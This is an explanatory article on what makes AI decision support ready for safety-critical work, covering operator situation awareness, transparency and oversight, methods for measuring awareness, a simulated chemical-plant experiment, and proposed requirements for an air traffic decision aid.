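# Readiness requirements for AI decision support in aviation, medicine, energy and other safety-critical work

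## What is AI decision support, and what does it mean for it to be ready?

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to give a person information, predictions or recommendations. The person then makes or approves the decision. These systems are now used in several safety-critical domains, where a wrong decision can cause death, serious injury or major damage, including aviation, medicine, nuclear power and electricity grid operation. The people who use the output at work, such as pilots, clinicians and control-room engineers, are the system's operators.

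Regulators and human-factors researchers, who study how equipment and work fit human abilities, ask for three things before an AI decision support system goes into use. The operator must keep an accurate picture of the situation. The system must show what its advice is based on and what its limits are. And a person must actually be able to notice and correct its errors. Readiness is evidence, gathered before use, that the system and its intended users together perform safely in the intended conditions.

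Decision support differs from other automation in who decides. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reproduces a scale from European air traffic research, which runs alongside the AI levels of the European aviation regulator, EASA. On the lower steps, the operator has full authority, and the system offers anything from analysis to a complete solution that the operator may accept or replace. Further up, the system picks the solution and carries it out while the operator supervises. At the top, there is no operator. A tool that carries out its own proposal at one click is still decision support, but if the operator accepts every proposal, it becomes close to automation in practice.

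Even a system called "advisory" can leave its users little say in the decision. Collision-avoidance equipment aboard airliners issues "resolution advisories", which tell the pilots to climb or descend. The pilots may fly the manoeuvre by hand, but they hardly choose it. According to *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a testbed for detecting conflicts in aviation, these advisories must always take precedence over a controller's instructions, as the mid-air collision at Überlingen made clear.

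### Two converging aircraft

An en route air traffic controller manages aircraft cruising between airports within one block of airspace, called a sector. Suppose two airliners in the sector are flying at 35,000 feet on converging tracks. The controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An AI tool predicts that they will pass 3 miles apart in six minutes, and it recommends turning the second aircraft 15 degrees right. The controller can radio that instruction (a "clearance"), choose a different one, or wait.

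Tools of this kind exist as prototypes. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that propose clearances. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these agents. Hawk follows rules and plans no further than the next clearance. Falcon optimises the plans of many aircraft jointly. Its display circles the traffic that constrains a chosen aircraft and draws the route Falcon has planned for that aircraft.

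AI already in live use in air traffic management can have a different job. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, a tool that combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, as Ryan reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). Controllers keep the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). SMART is also decision support, but managing traffic flow leaves more time to reconsider a decision than separating two aircraft does.

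### Situation awareness

Controllers have long spoken of having "the picture". The researcher Mica Endsley gave the idea its standard definition in 1988, under the name situation awareness, and divided it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, worked out what each level demands of a controller, partly by interviewing eight controllers who were then teaching at the FAA's academy. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, set out how each level breaks down. Applied to the two airliners, their lists look like this:

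| Level | What the controller needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, heading and speed; the clearances already given, and whether the pilots read them back correctly | The data are missing or hard to see, or the controller does not look, misreads them or forgets |
| Comprehension | The present distance between the two, and how it compares with the minimum; whether each is keeping to its clearance; how accurate the data are | The controller sees the numbers but misjudges their meaning, often by assuming the usual pattern |
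| Projection | Where both will be in six minutes; what a 15-degree turn would do to other traffic | The controller extends the present trend in a straight line when an aircraft is about to do something else |

Most problems seem to start with perception. The 1997 report describes an analysis of 33 incidents involving controllers, in which 69 per cent of the problems were in perception, 19 per cent in comprehension and 12 per cent in projection. The incidents came from a voluntary reporting scheme, so they are not a fair sample of all errors. Still, the most common perceptual failure was not monitoring the data, usually because another task had distracted the controller, and a tool that appears to monitor the traffic gives people another reason to look elsewhere.

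Awareness is distinct from the decision that follows it. A novice may understand exactly how the two aircraft will converge but not know the right remedy, while an expert who misunderstands the situation can confidently choose the wrong one. Awareness also has to be maintained. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011 in which the controller had recognised the possible conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks, and did not follow it up or mention it to the relief controller. One of the pilots swerved at the last minute, and 24 people were hurt.

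An operator and an AI tool need shared situation awareness, which means they agree on the parts of the situation that both need for the task. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) warns that mismatches are likely because people and AI systems draw on different sensors and interpret the information differently. For example, suppose the pilot of the second airliner has just asked by radio to descend, but the tool has no access to speech. The tool may recommend a turn that is correct for the traffic in its data but that the descent would make unnecessary.

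### Transparency, explainability and oversight

An air traffic controller deciding whether to follow a recommended turn needs to know something about both the tool and that particular recommendation.

Transparency means making a system's purpose, limits, current state and performance visible to those who use or assess it. The controller's screen could show which aircraft the prediction takes into account, how old the radar data are, how certain the prediction is, and whether the developers ever tested the tool with thunderstorms in the sector. Explainability is the system's capacity to give understandable and valid reasons for a particular output. Here the reasons might be that a third aircraft below rules out a descent, and that turning the first airliner would add more distance to its route. The reasons must be valid because a fluent reason that played no part in the calculation can persuade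 a controller without showing how the system reached its advice.

Writers use the terms "explainability" and "transparency" differently. Procter and colleagues treat explainability as one part of transparency, as does a National Academies committee. The committee distinguishes a live display of what the system is doing from explanations of its past actions. It argues that people cannot absorb long explanations when their workload is high, so in fast work explanations mostly improve the operator's understanding for next time, while operators rely on the live display to make the decision itself. For example, a controller with six minutes and a busy radio frequency can take in a circled aircraft and a confidence level, but would struggle to read a page of reasoning.

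Human oversight means that a person has both the ability and the authority to monitor a system, notice its errors, and correct, override or stop it. The National Academies adopt a definition of meaningful human control that includes "timely, informed choices", and a choice made too late does not give a person control.

Any of these can fail while the others hold:

- The tool gives a sound reason for the turn, and the controller has time to refuse it, but nothing on the screen reveals that the position of one aircraft is half a minute old. Transparency has failed.
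- The screen shows fresh data, high confidence and conditions well within the tested range, but not why the tool prefers a turn to a descent. The controller can only check the advice by solving the problem again from scratch. That is a failure of explainability.
- Display and reasons are both excellent, and the recommendation appears forty seconds before the aircraft come too close, while the controller is talking to someone else. Or local procedure requires a supervisor's consent to depart from it. Oversight exists on paper only.
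- The controller understands the advice, agrees with it and is free to reject it, but has stopped following the rest of the sector and does not know that a third aircraft is climbing into the path of the turn. Situation awareness has gone, with everything else in order.

Procter and colleagues point out that controllers may still not trust a transparent and safe agent if its way of controlling falls short of their professional standards. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A controller who refuses every suggestion gets no benefit from the tool but still has to deal with it on the screen.

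### Why an accurate model may be unready

Developers usually report how often a model is right on test data, which are examples held back from its training. This score is useful, but it applies only to situations like those in the test. Every system has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for and have shown it to work in. A tool that learned from one region's traffic may do worse in another with different routes and weather. Conditions can also change after the test, so a model that was accurate in spring may be less accurate by winter. An average score also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 but its errors all occur in rare, crowded, stormy conditions, the score is a poor guide to how it performs when the controller most needs help.

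A second difficulty would remain even with perfect test data. As Stroeve and colleagues put it, safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI system, because its effect depends on the other equipment, the people and the procedures around it. A little arithmetic makes the point. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that the controller catches. Wrong advice then gets through in a share of cases equal to

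*e* × (1 − *c*).

Two hypothetical tools illustrate how a more accurate model can be more dangerous in use. The first is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and controllers catch 90 per cent of its errors, so bad advice gets through twice in a thousand cases. The second is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, but its errors look so plausible that controllers catch only half of them, and bad advice gets through five times in a thousand. A full account would also include cases in which a controller overrules good advice and does something worse. Testing the model alone cannot measure *c*, the share of its errors that controllers catch.

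### The ironies of automation

There is an old argument that *c* does not stay constant as *e* falls, so better models may not always make work safer. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about process plants and flight decks long before machine learning reached either. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. They automate whatever they know how to automate, and the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hardest ones, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

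Automation then takes away what operators need to do those tasks well. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, which people build up only by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need time to get a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to do this, whereas someone who must step in suddenly has no time to prepare. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken.

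Bainbridge argued that when an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than people do, checking its decisions in real time is "an impossible task" for a person. The person can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the organisation thought inadequate. Bainbridge also argued that if people must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

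How much of this applies to decision support is debatable. A controller who approves every clearance is busier than a plant operator watching steady dials, so the half-hour limit on attention applies less directly. The point about skill applies fully, because Bainbridge was writing specifically about advice when she said that people who follow it react more slowly than people who work out the actions for themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". A controller who has accepted ten thousand good turns from a tool has had very little recent practice at devising one. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

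Forty years on, Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extended the argument with five ironies specific to AI:

1. AI is still not that intelligent, so people must make up for its gaps.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the harder it is for people to understand, particularly when it goes on learning and changes under them.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings, since they often do not realise that their own awareness has slipped.
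4. The more intelligent it is, the more obscure its limits and biases, and the harder it is to tell when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it. Confident prose strips out the cues, such as the source and age of the data, by which people normally judge information.

The first claim has held up least well, because Endsley supported it with the ChatGPT of early 2023 and AI has improved a lot since. The other claims are predictions that oversight gets harder as AI systems improve, so they do not depend on AI being weak.

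The third irony stems from what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Human-factors researchers describe such people as "out of the loop", meaning that they are slower to detect a problem and then slower to understand it. Endsley attributes this to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement, and cites major accidents in power grids and oil drilling as well as aviation. Air traffic controllers maintain their awareness partly through routine work. Endsley and Rodgers worried in their 1997 report that high automation would remove many of these tasks and leave controllers as monitors. In the terms used above, *c* may fall along with *e*.

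Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, is a separate hazard that can affect even an alert controller. The controller may act on wrong advice and turn the second aircraft into the path of a third, or may miss a conflict because the tool gave no warning. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how the first kind of error can happen. People anchor on the recommendation and gather information with it already in mind, which favours whatever confirms it, instead of forming their own view and then comparing it with the machine's. For example, a controller who has read "turn right" studies the airspace to the right. A human check on an AI system is therefore not an independent second opinion, and a safety case that multiplies the human and AI error rates together will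 be too optimistic.

### What has to be ready

The question "is it ready?" can therefore refer to any of three things, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

The model is the easiest to examine because developers can test it without a controller present. They can measure how often its predicted distances between aircraft are correct, in which conditions they are wrong, and whether it flags cases outside its operational design domain.

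The operator and the system together need a different kind of test, with real controllers, realistic traffic and some wrong advice from the system. HFES asks for proof that operators can detect the system's deficiencies and safely take over in the time available. It also wants the test to account for low vigilance and competing tasks, because an alert volunteer who knows the experiment is about AI errors will find more of them than a tired controller near the end of a shift. Engineers can rate this aspect of a system's maturity using human readiness levels, which complement the older technology readiness levels.

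The organisation that deploys the tool decides how many aircraft each controller handles, whether controllers still get to separate traffic unaided, who retrains them after a software update has changed the tool's behaviour, and what happens after a mistake. Stroeve and colleagues argue that "just culture", the practice of protecting staff who made an honest and reasonable judgement, must cover the choice of whether to follow AI advice. If controllers face an inquiry when they wrongly reject a recommended turn, but can blame the tool when they accept a bad one, most will learn to accept its advice, even with a good display and a clear right to refuse.

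## How is an operator's situation awareness measured, and what does AI do to it?

A casual observer can't tell whether an air traffic controller understands why a recommended turn is right or just clicked "accept", so researchers ask questions or infer situation awareness from ratings, eye movements or behaviour. They measure it because awareness tends to go with good performance. A meta-analysis by Endsley, cited by the National Academies, found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. AI advice can weaken that link, because an operator can perform well by following the advice without understanding the situation.

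### SAGAT: freeze, blank and ask

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what operators know at a moment they did not expect. It requires a simulator, and it runs as follows:

1. Researchers list what the operator needs to know for the job and write questions at each of the three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.
2. The operator works through a realistic scenario. At an unannounced moment, the researchers freeze the simulation and blank the screens.
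3. The operator answers a batch of the questions from memory.
4. The researchers compare each answer with the simulator's record of the true state, allow a set margin of error, and mark it right or wrong.
5. The simulation resumes until the next freeze. The score is the share of correct answers at each level.

The main advantage of SAGAT is that its scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. Its main weakness is that it tests memory. A controller who knows exactly where to read an altitude may not memorise it, and would then be marked wrong. The freezes also interrupt the work, so the method can't be used with live traffic, and each freeze measures awareness only at that instant.

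According to the National Academies, the user of an AI system must be aware of its status, its performance and the information it holds, among other things. A SAGAT test of an AI tool therefore needs questions about the tool as well as the traffic, such as whether the tool's prediction includes the descent a pilot has just requested.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten controllers each handle two equally hard traffic scenarios, one with AI advice and one without, and half the controllers start with the advice. Each scenario contains four conflicts between aircraft and four freezes, and at each freeze the controllers answer three questions per level. Each condition therefore yields 120 answers per level and 40 conflicts.

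One freeze comes just after a controller has accepted the tool's advice to turn the second of two converging airliners. Three of the nine questions are:

| Level | Question | True state | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the second airliner's altitude? | 35,000 feet | 35,000 feet | Right |
| Comprehension | Which aircraft, if any, is not following its clearance? | A third aircraft has drifted off its heading | None | Wrong |
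| Projection | How close would the two airliners have passed without the turn? | 3 miles | 3 miles | Right |

The turn was a good decision, and the drifting aircraft does not affect it. It will matter for the next decision, and the controller does not know about it. Across all ten controllers, the results are:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 96 of 120 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
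| Comprehension | 84 of 120 (70%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Projection | 66 of 120 (55%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Conflicts resolved correctly | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Decisions improved by 15 percentage points while comprehension fell by 20. Averaging the three levels of awareness would show only a small drop, from 68 to 63 per cent, and hide both the fall in comprehension and the rise in projection. The rise in projection may not mean that controllers became better at predicting, because the tool displays the predicted distance and a controller can recall the number without working it out.

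Suppose the tool's advice was right in 36 of the 40 conflicts. Controllers who accepted every recommendation without looking at the traffic would then resolve 90 per cent of them. The decision score cannot show whether anyone would have caught the four errors, but the comprehension score gives some reason to doubt it. Even a 20-point fall needs careful statistical analysis, though, because the 120 answers come from only ten controllers and are not independent.

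Researchers can extend the method to shared situation awareness by comparing the operator's answers with the tool's data as well as with the actual situation. Someone may notice a mismatch between the operator's belief and the tool's data, but if both contain the same error, for instance because the operator copied it from the tool, nothing on the screen will prompt the operator to check.

### SPAM: questions while the work goes on

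The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screens on and the simulation running. The researcher, who may play a colleague calling on the operator's telephone line, first asks whether the operator is ready for a question. The delay before the operator agrees is a measure of workload. The researcher then asks the question, and the time to a correct answer is the measure of awareness.

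The reasoning is that someone with the answer in mind replies at once, someone who knows where to look replies a little later, and someone who has lost track of the situation has to search. Unlike SAGAT, SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where information is. Strybel describes work by Durso and colleagues in which these response times predicted novice air traffic controllers' performance, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive skill.

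The drawback is that answering the questions interferes with the job. Zhang (2016) tested controller students in realistic en route simulations. The students performed worse just after SPAM questions than just before them or in the matching periods of a run without questions. Asking "ready?" first apparently did not prevent this. A question about one aircraft can also make the controller look at it, creating some of the awareness the researcher wanted to measure.

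### SART, and why self-ratings can mislead

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators complete after a scenario. They rate ten aspects of the experience, which fall into three groups:

- Demand (*D*) covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply (*S*) covers the attention the operator had to give: alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity.
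- Understanding (*U*) covers the quantity and quality of the information, and how familiar the situation was.

The researcher adds up the ratings in each group and calculates

SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

SART is easy to administer and does not interrupt the task, but people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. The controller in the example does not realize they overlooked the drifting aircraft. Because the conflict ended well, they may also believe they understood it.

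The formula itself can also make self-rated awareness differ from measured awareness. For example, invented ratings of *U* = 15, *D* = 12 and *S* = 18 give a score of 21. If an AI tool makes the same traffic feel calmer, *D* might fall to 8 and the score would rise to 25, although the operator understands no more than before. The score can also fall, because an operator who relaxes and concentrates less will have a lower *S*.

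### Eye tracking

Eye-tracking glasses record where the operator looks and for how long, how the eyes jump between points, and how wide the pupils are. Researchers mark out areas of the display, such as the alarm list or the AI's suggestion box, and count how often the operator looks at each. The glasses record continuously, and the operator does not have to answer any questions.

Eye tracking is best at revealing failures of perception, since an operator who never looked at a gauge probably does not know its reading. It reveals much less about comprehension and projection. People can stare at a number without understanding it, and pupils respond to stress, mental effort and light.

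### The simulated chemical plant

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations combined three of these methods in one experiment on control-room support. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. Ninety-two volunteers ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers split them into four equal groups, each with a different set of aids:

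| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white, no priorities | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

After 30 to 45 minutes of training, every participant faced the same three faults, in order of difficulty. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and slow the pump in the meantime to maintain the pressure. The third began with a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, during a flood of alarms.

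The AI system had two parts. The first was a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model that the team built largely from the plant's physical equations. It flagged a fault when the readings were inconsistent, projected the plant's state up to ten minutes ahead, and selected the action with the best expected outcome, including losses from possible accidents. The second part, which the team trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error), turned a recommended range into an exact setting. For the first fault, the diagram gave a recommended nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second part gave 5.6. As a safeguard, the system displayed the exact figure only if it was within the range.

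After each scenario, participants filled in SART and the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, and the simulator logged their actions. During each scenario, the researchers also asked three SPAM questions, one per level of awareness. They scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5 for quality, whereas the usual method is to time them.

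### What alarms and procedures changed

Amazu and colleagues first compared how well supported the participants felt. Group 1 rated its help in telling urgent alarms from minor ones lower than group 2 did, averaging 2.8 against 4.4 in the first scenario and 2.2 against 4.1 in the third. The published means and standard deviations imply large gaps, of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations. Group 1's screen showed no alarm priorities, so the ratings mostly confirm that participants noticed they were missing.

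Procedures made less difference. Their ratings did not differ significantly in any scenario between paper and on-screen procedures, or between the on-screen group and the AI group. In the second scenario, the group with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated its procedures 4.6, significantly higher than the AI group's 4.0. The paper interprets the similar ratings from the on-screen and AI groups as a sign that adding AI had not disrupted the other aids.

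These figures measure how well supported operators felt, and an operator can feel well supported but have poor situation awareness. Observed behaviour gives a better hint about awareness. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that people without prioritised alarms found the critical one by trial and error. They reacted more slowly, opened more plant diagrams than they needed and sometimes followed the wrong procedure first.

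### What the AI advice changed

Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the AI advice, so comparing them isolates its effect. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, made that comparison with 48 participants:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from fault to first control action, scenario 1 | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Significant (*p* < 0.01) |
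| Same, scenario 2 | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Significant (*p* < 0.01) |
| Same, scenario 3 | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | Not significant (*p* = 0.14) |
| Awareness by self-rating (SART) | – | – | None significant on any of the ten items |
| Awareness by questioning (SPAM) | Higher | Lower | Significant (*p* < 0.01) |
| Overall workload index | – | – | Not significant (*p* = 0.59) |

The AI group acted much sooner on the first two faults, by about 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations based on the published figures. Part of that gain came from earlier warning, because the AI could point to a fault before the alarm sounded. The advantage shrank in the third scenario, where the alarms were most confusing and help would have been most useful. The two groups did not differ in that scenario on the researchers' overall measure of performance.

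The people with AI advice scored lower on the SPAM questions than those without it, though both groups rated their own awareness about the same. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give no effect size for the difference in SPAM scores. They suggest that the people with AI advice relied too much on the system, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. They conclude that operators should use such advice when time is too short for the normal procedures, and otherwise work through the procedures themselves.

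They also conclude that the AI reduced workload, though their data support this only weakly. People with AI advice felt less frustrated and had a slightly lower heart rate, but the overall workload index did not change.

The fall in awareness is less certain than the *p*-value suggests, because the two groups did not take quite the same test. Amazu and colleagues list a question for the AI group about what the AI's advice concerned, while the other group had to say which alarm to check first and why. The AI group's first question could also come as early as the second minute, rather than about the sixth, which left them less time to understand the situation. The researchers who scored the answers could also see who had the AI.

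The AI group also scored significantly lower on the third question, which was the same for everyone: what will change in the system now that you have acted, and why? Because the question did not differ between groups, this result counts in favour of a real effect. Anticipating the result of one's own action is projection, and people who carry out a recommended step have less need to think about what it will do.

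The experiment does not show whether this loss of awareness would have led to accidents. The team treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the results cannot be used to estimate *c*, the share of a tool's errors that its users catch. Most of the participants were students. An experienced operator might check the advice faster, or might start with more situation awareness and so have more to lose.

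Members of the AI group also differed in how they used the advice. Amazu and colleagues saw many ignore it and use the familiar procedures, while others turned to the AI only when they ran short of time. Some tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The group's average therefore reflects the effect of having access to advice, and may understate or overstate the effect of following it.

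### Later analyses

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) added the eye-tracking data to the same comparison. During critical alarms, people with AI advice looked mostly at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, and they opened fewer plant diagrams. Their gaze rested longer on each point and their pupils were smaller. The researchers interpreted this as focused attention to a task that felt less demanding, but noted that long fixations can come from deep processing, interest or confusion.

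The paper contradicts itself on the main question, reporting lower situation awareness with AI in its results and discussion but higher awareness in its abstract and conclusion. The results are more likely to be correct because they match the earlier analysis.

However, Abbas and colleagues found that individuals who kept closer to the AI's suggested settings had higher SPAM scores, as did those who found its advice easier to understand. Good explanations may support awareness. The pattern may also be an effect of the test, because some of the AI group's questions were about the advice itself, and people who had followed it closely would answer them better.

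Neither questions nor glasses suit daily operations, so *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) instead used the simulator's logs from all 92 participants to predict who would respond correctly to an alarm. The logs show how quickly people acted and how many procedures and diagrams they opened, and some of these measures did predict success. A real plant could collect such data every day. But these measures predict outcomes, so they have the same weakness as the decision score in the worked example: an operator who obeys good advice without understanding it will still appear aware of the situation.

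All of these papers draw on one experiment, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Mancuso (2025), for example, writes that lower levels of automation support awareness but require more mental effort, and cites Abbas and colleagues as part of the support for this claim. The idea is plausible and fits older research on people who are out of the loop, but a single student experiment with unequal questions is weak evidence about AI advice in particular.

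Evaluators of such aids do not always measure awareness, so there are fewer tests of how the aids affect it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe two earlier aids for nuclear operators. Hsieh and colleagues tested one in 2012 on 32 graduate students, who made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time to decide. In 2022, Kang and Lee reported faster emergency responses with the other. Neither team measured awareness. Two cases do not establish how common this omission is, but they show how it can make a tool look better than it is. The AI in the formaldehyde plant would have appeared to have no drawbacks if it had been judged only on speed and self-ratings.

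## What must a decision aid be able to do to keep its user aware of the situation?

In the simulated formaldehyde plant, people with AI advice acted sooner but answered questions about the plant less well. One response is to change what the aid can do. In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes ten requirements for AI decision support, arguing that an aid can support its user's situation awareness only if it maintains something similar itself. Hildebrandt, a researcher at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, calls this artificial situation awareness. The term refers to a list of engineering requirements that someone can compare with an actual design, and does not imply that software is conscious.

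The first three requirements come from Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection, and most of the others come from research on how people and machines share awareness and authority. Hildebrandt illustrates the requirements with a simulated air traffic sector. The pilot of aircraft A asks to deviate left around bad weather, which creates a conflict with aircraft B, and the controller has four to five minutes to resolve it.

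### Following the traffic

Real-time perception means the system continuously takes in aircraft positions, weather reports and pilots' radio calls. Without the radio calls, it would learn of an aircraft's turn only from radar.

Structured comprehension uses domain knowledge to combine those data into one picture. In the example, the software looks up the applicable separation standard and finds that controllers resolved similar deviations in this sector with descents. Without this step, the screen shows bad weather and two tracks, and the controller has to work out that they form a single problem.

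A decision aid has to run projections all the time, since a controller who has not noticed a problem will not ask about it. The software in the example already has A and B on a watchlist because their paths were converging. A tool that started calculating only when the controller asked would use up part of the four minutes.

Temporal depth is access to the history of the operation, from the last few seconds to past weeks. A system without it could propose a turn that the pilot refused a minute ago. The history also has to be accurate. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine language models play the controller in 36 exchanges from a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. When the models worked from their own earlier replies, errors could build up. One model kept answering "Roger" when it should have ended radar service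 and handed the aircraft over to Hayward. It answered the same call correctly when the history contained the real controller's earlier words instead.

### Showing what lies behind the advice

To be transparent, a decision aid must let controllers inspect its internal state, such as the age of the weather report behind its advice to descend aircraft A.

To be auditable, a decision aid must keep a complete record of how it reasoned from the data to its output, including what its knowledge base contained at the time. Without that record, investigators of a loss of separation between aircraft could not tell whether the weather feed, the separation rule or the language model was at fault.

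Hildebrandt expects a diagram and log of every processing step to serve both investigators and controllers. The full record suits an investigator, but a controller needs a much shorter version on screen, and Hildebrandt has not yet tested such a version on anyone.

### Choosing when and how to step in

Operator state modelling is a running estimate of the controller's workload, attention, awareness and trust in the system. Without it, an alert looks the same to a controller with three aircraft as to one with twenty. Hildebrandt's design relies on rough signs such as the traffic count and how the controller uses the software. *AWARE*, from Johannes Kepler University Linz, describes a more ambitious project that aims to infer what controllers are trying to do by tracking their attention and comparing it with the tasks that need solving.

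Governed activation means that explicit rules determine how strongly the system intervenes. The rules take account of severity, time pressure, whether the consequences are reversible, who has authority and how confident the system is. There are four levels in the air traffic design:

- inform, for minor matters
- recommend, when there is time to think
- recommend with urgency
- act with confirmation, when the situation is critical and the controller can accept with a single action

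The conflict between A and B calls for an urgent recommendation because time is short and the controller's workload is moderate. A system without such rules might present every conflict as an emergency, or act when it should only advise. Hildebrandt excludes fully autonomous action because controllers are legally responsible for separation. The software can also only read operational data and never sends commands, but Hildebrandt does not explain what the controller's single action would then trigger.

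### Catching its own mistakes

Hildebrandt divides the work among several software agents, whose outputs can contradict each other. One may predict a conflict in four minutes while another predicts that the aircraft will pass safely. Inter-agent coherence requires the system to detect and resolve such contradictions before they reach the controller. Otherwise the controller has to decide which of two incompatible messages to believe, which leaves less time to respond.

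A self-monitoring system continuously checks whether its stated confidence matches its past accuracy, whether its data are stale and whether the situation is outside the tested range. Without these checks, a system can report "no conflict" with full confidence after its radar feed has frozen. Hildebrandt also wants the system to monitor its processing time, because agents that exchange messages and query databases may produce a good answer too late. When time is short, the system should switch to a faster method, such as using prepared responses.

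The display and the activation rules both depend on the result of self-monitoring. If self-monitoring mistakenly assigns high confidence to wrong advice, the controller would see that confidence next to the advice, and the system would present the advice more forcefully.

### How three kinds of system rate

Hildebrandt rates three ways of building a decision aid on a large language model. The simplest uses the model alone, as a chat assistant. The second, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a collection of documents and passes relevant extracts to the model. The third, an agentic workflow, divides the work among several agents that each do one job. Some agents are language models, and others are ordinary code that, for example, calculates the distance between aircraft. The agents share a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts and relations. One part of the graph holds rules that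 only experts may change, and the other holds the live traffic picture, with the time of each entry and the agent that wrote it.

| Requirement | Model alone | With document retrieval | Agents with knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time perception | No | No | Yes |
| Structured comprehension | Minimal | Partial | Yes |
| Projection | Minimal | No | Yes |
| Temporal depth | No | Partial | Yes |
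| Transparency | No | Partial | Yes |
| Operator state modelling | No | No | Yes |
| Auditability | No | Partial | Yes |
| Governed activation | No | No | Yes |
| Inter-agent coherence | No | No | Yes |
| Self-monitoring | No | No | Yes |

Hildebrandt argues that a chat model has no live connection to the traffic and no lasting memory, and that nobody can inspect its knowledge. Retrieval helps find a rule or procedure, but it selects text by similarity of meaning and may miss the passage that matters most. It also treats the situation as a set of fixed documents. The third design has a component for each requirement, and Hildebrandt concludes that only this kind of system can meet them all.

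### A design argument, not a trial

The ratings describe what each kind of system could do in principle. No controller has used the system, and Hildebrandt calls the requirements "proposed rather than validated". The next step is to build a prototype and test its effect on awareness, workload, trust and decisions.

The argument does not fully support the claim that only agents with a knowledge graph are adequate. The table compares a model alone with a model plus data feeds, a database, rules and a supervisor, so the model alone could hardly have done well. The table has no column for agents without a knowledge graph, though an ordinary database with time-stamped entries might provide the history and the audit trail just as well. Retrieval also scores lower than the model alone on projection, which is odd because a retrieval system contains a model.

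The case against using a chat model alone is more convincing. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that their models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but fell short on its operational content. Newer models are better than the ones they tested, but even an excellent model has no information about the traffic until someone connects it to the data.

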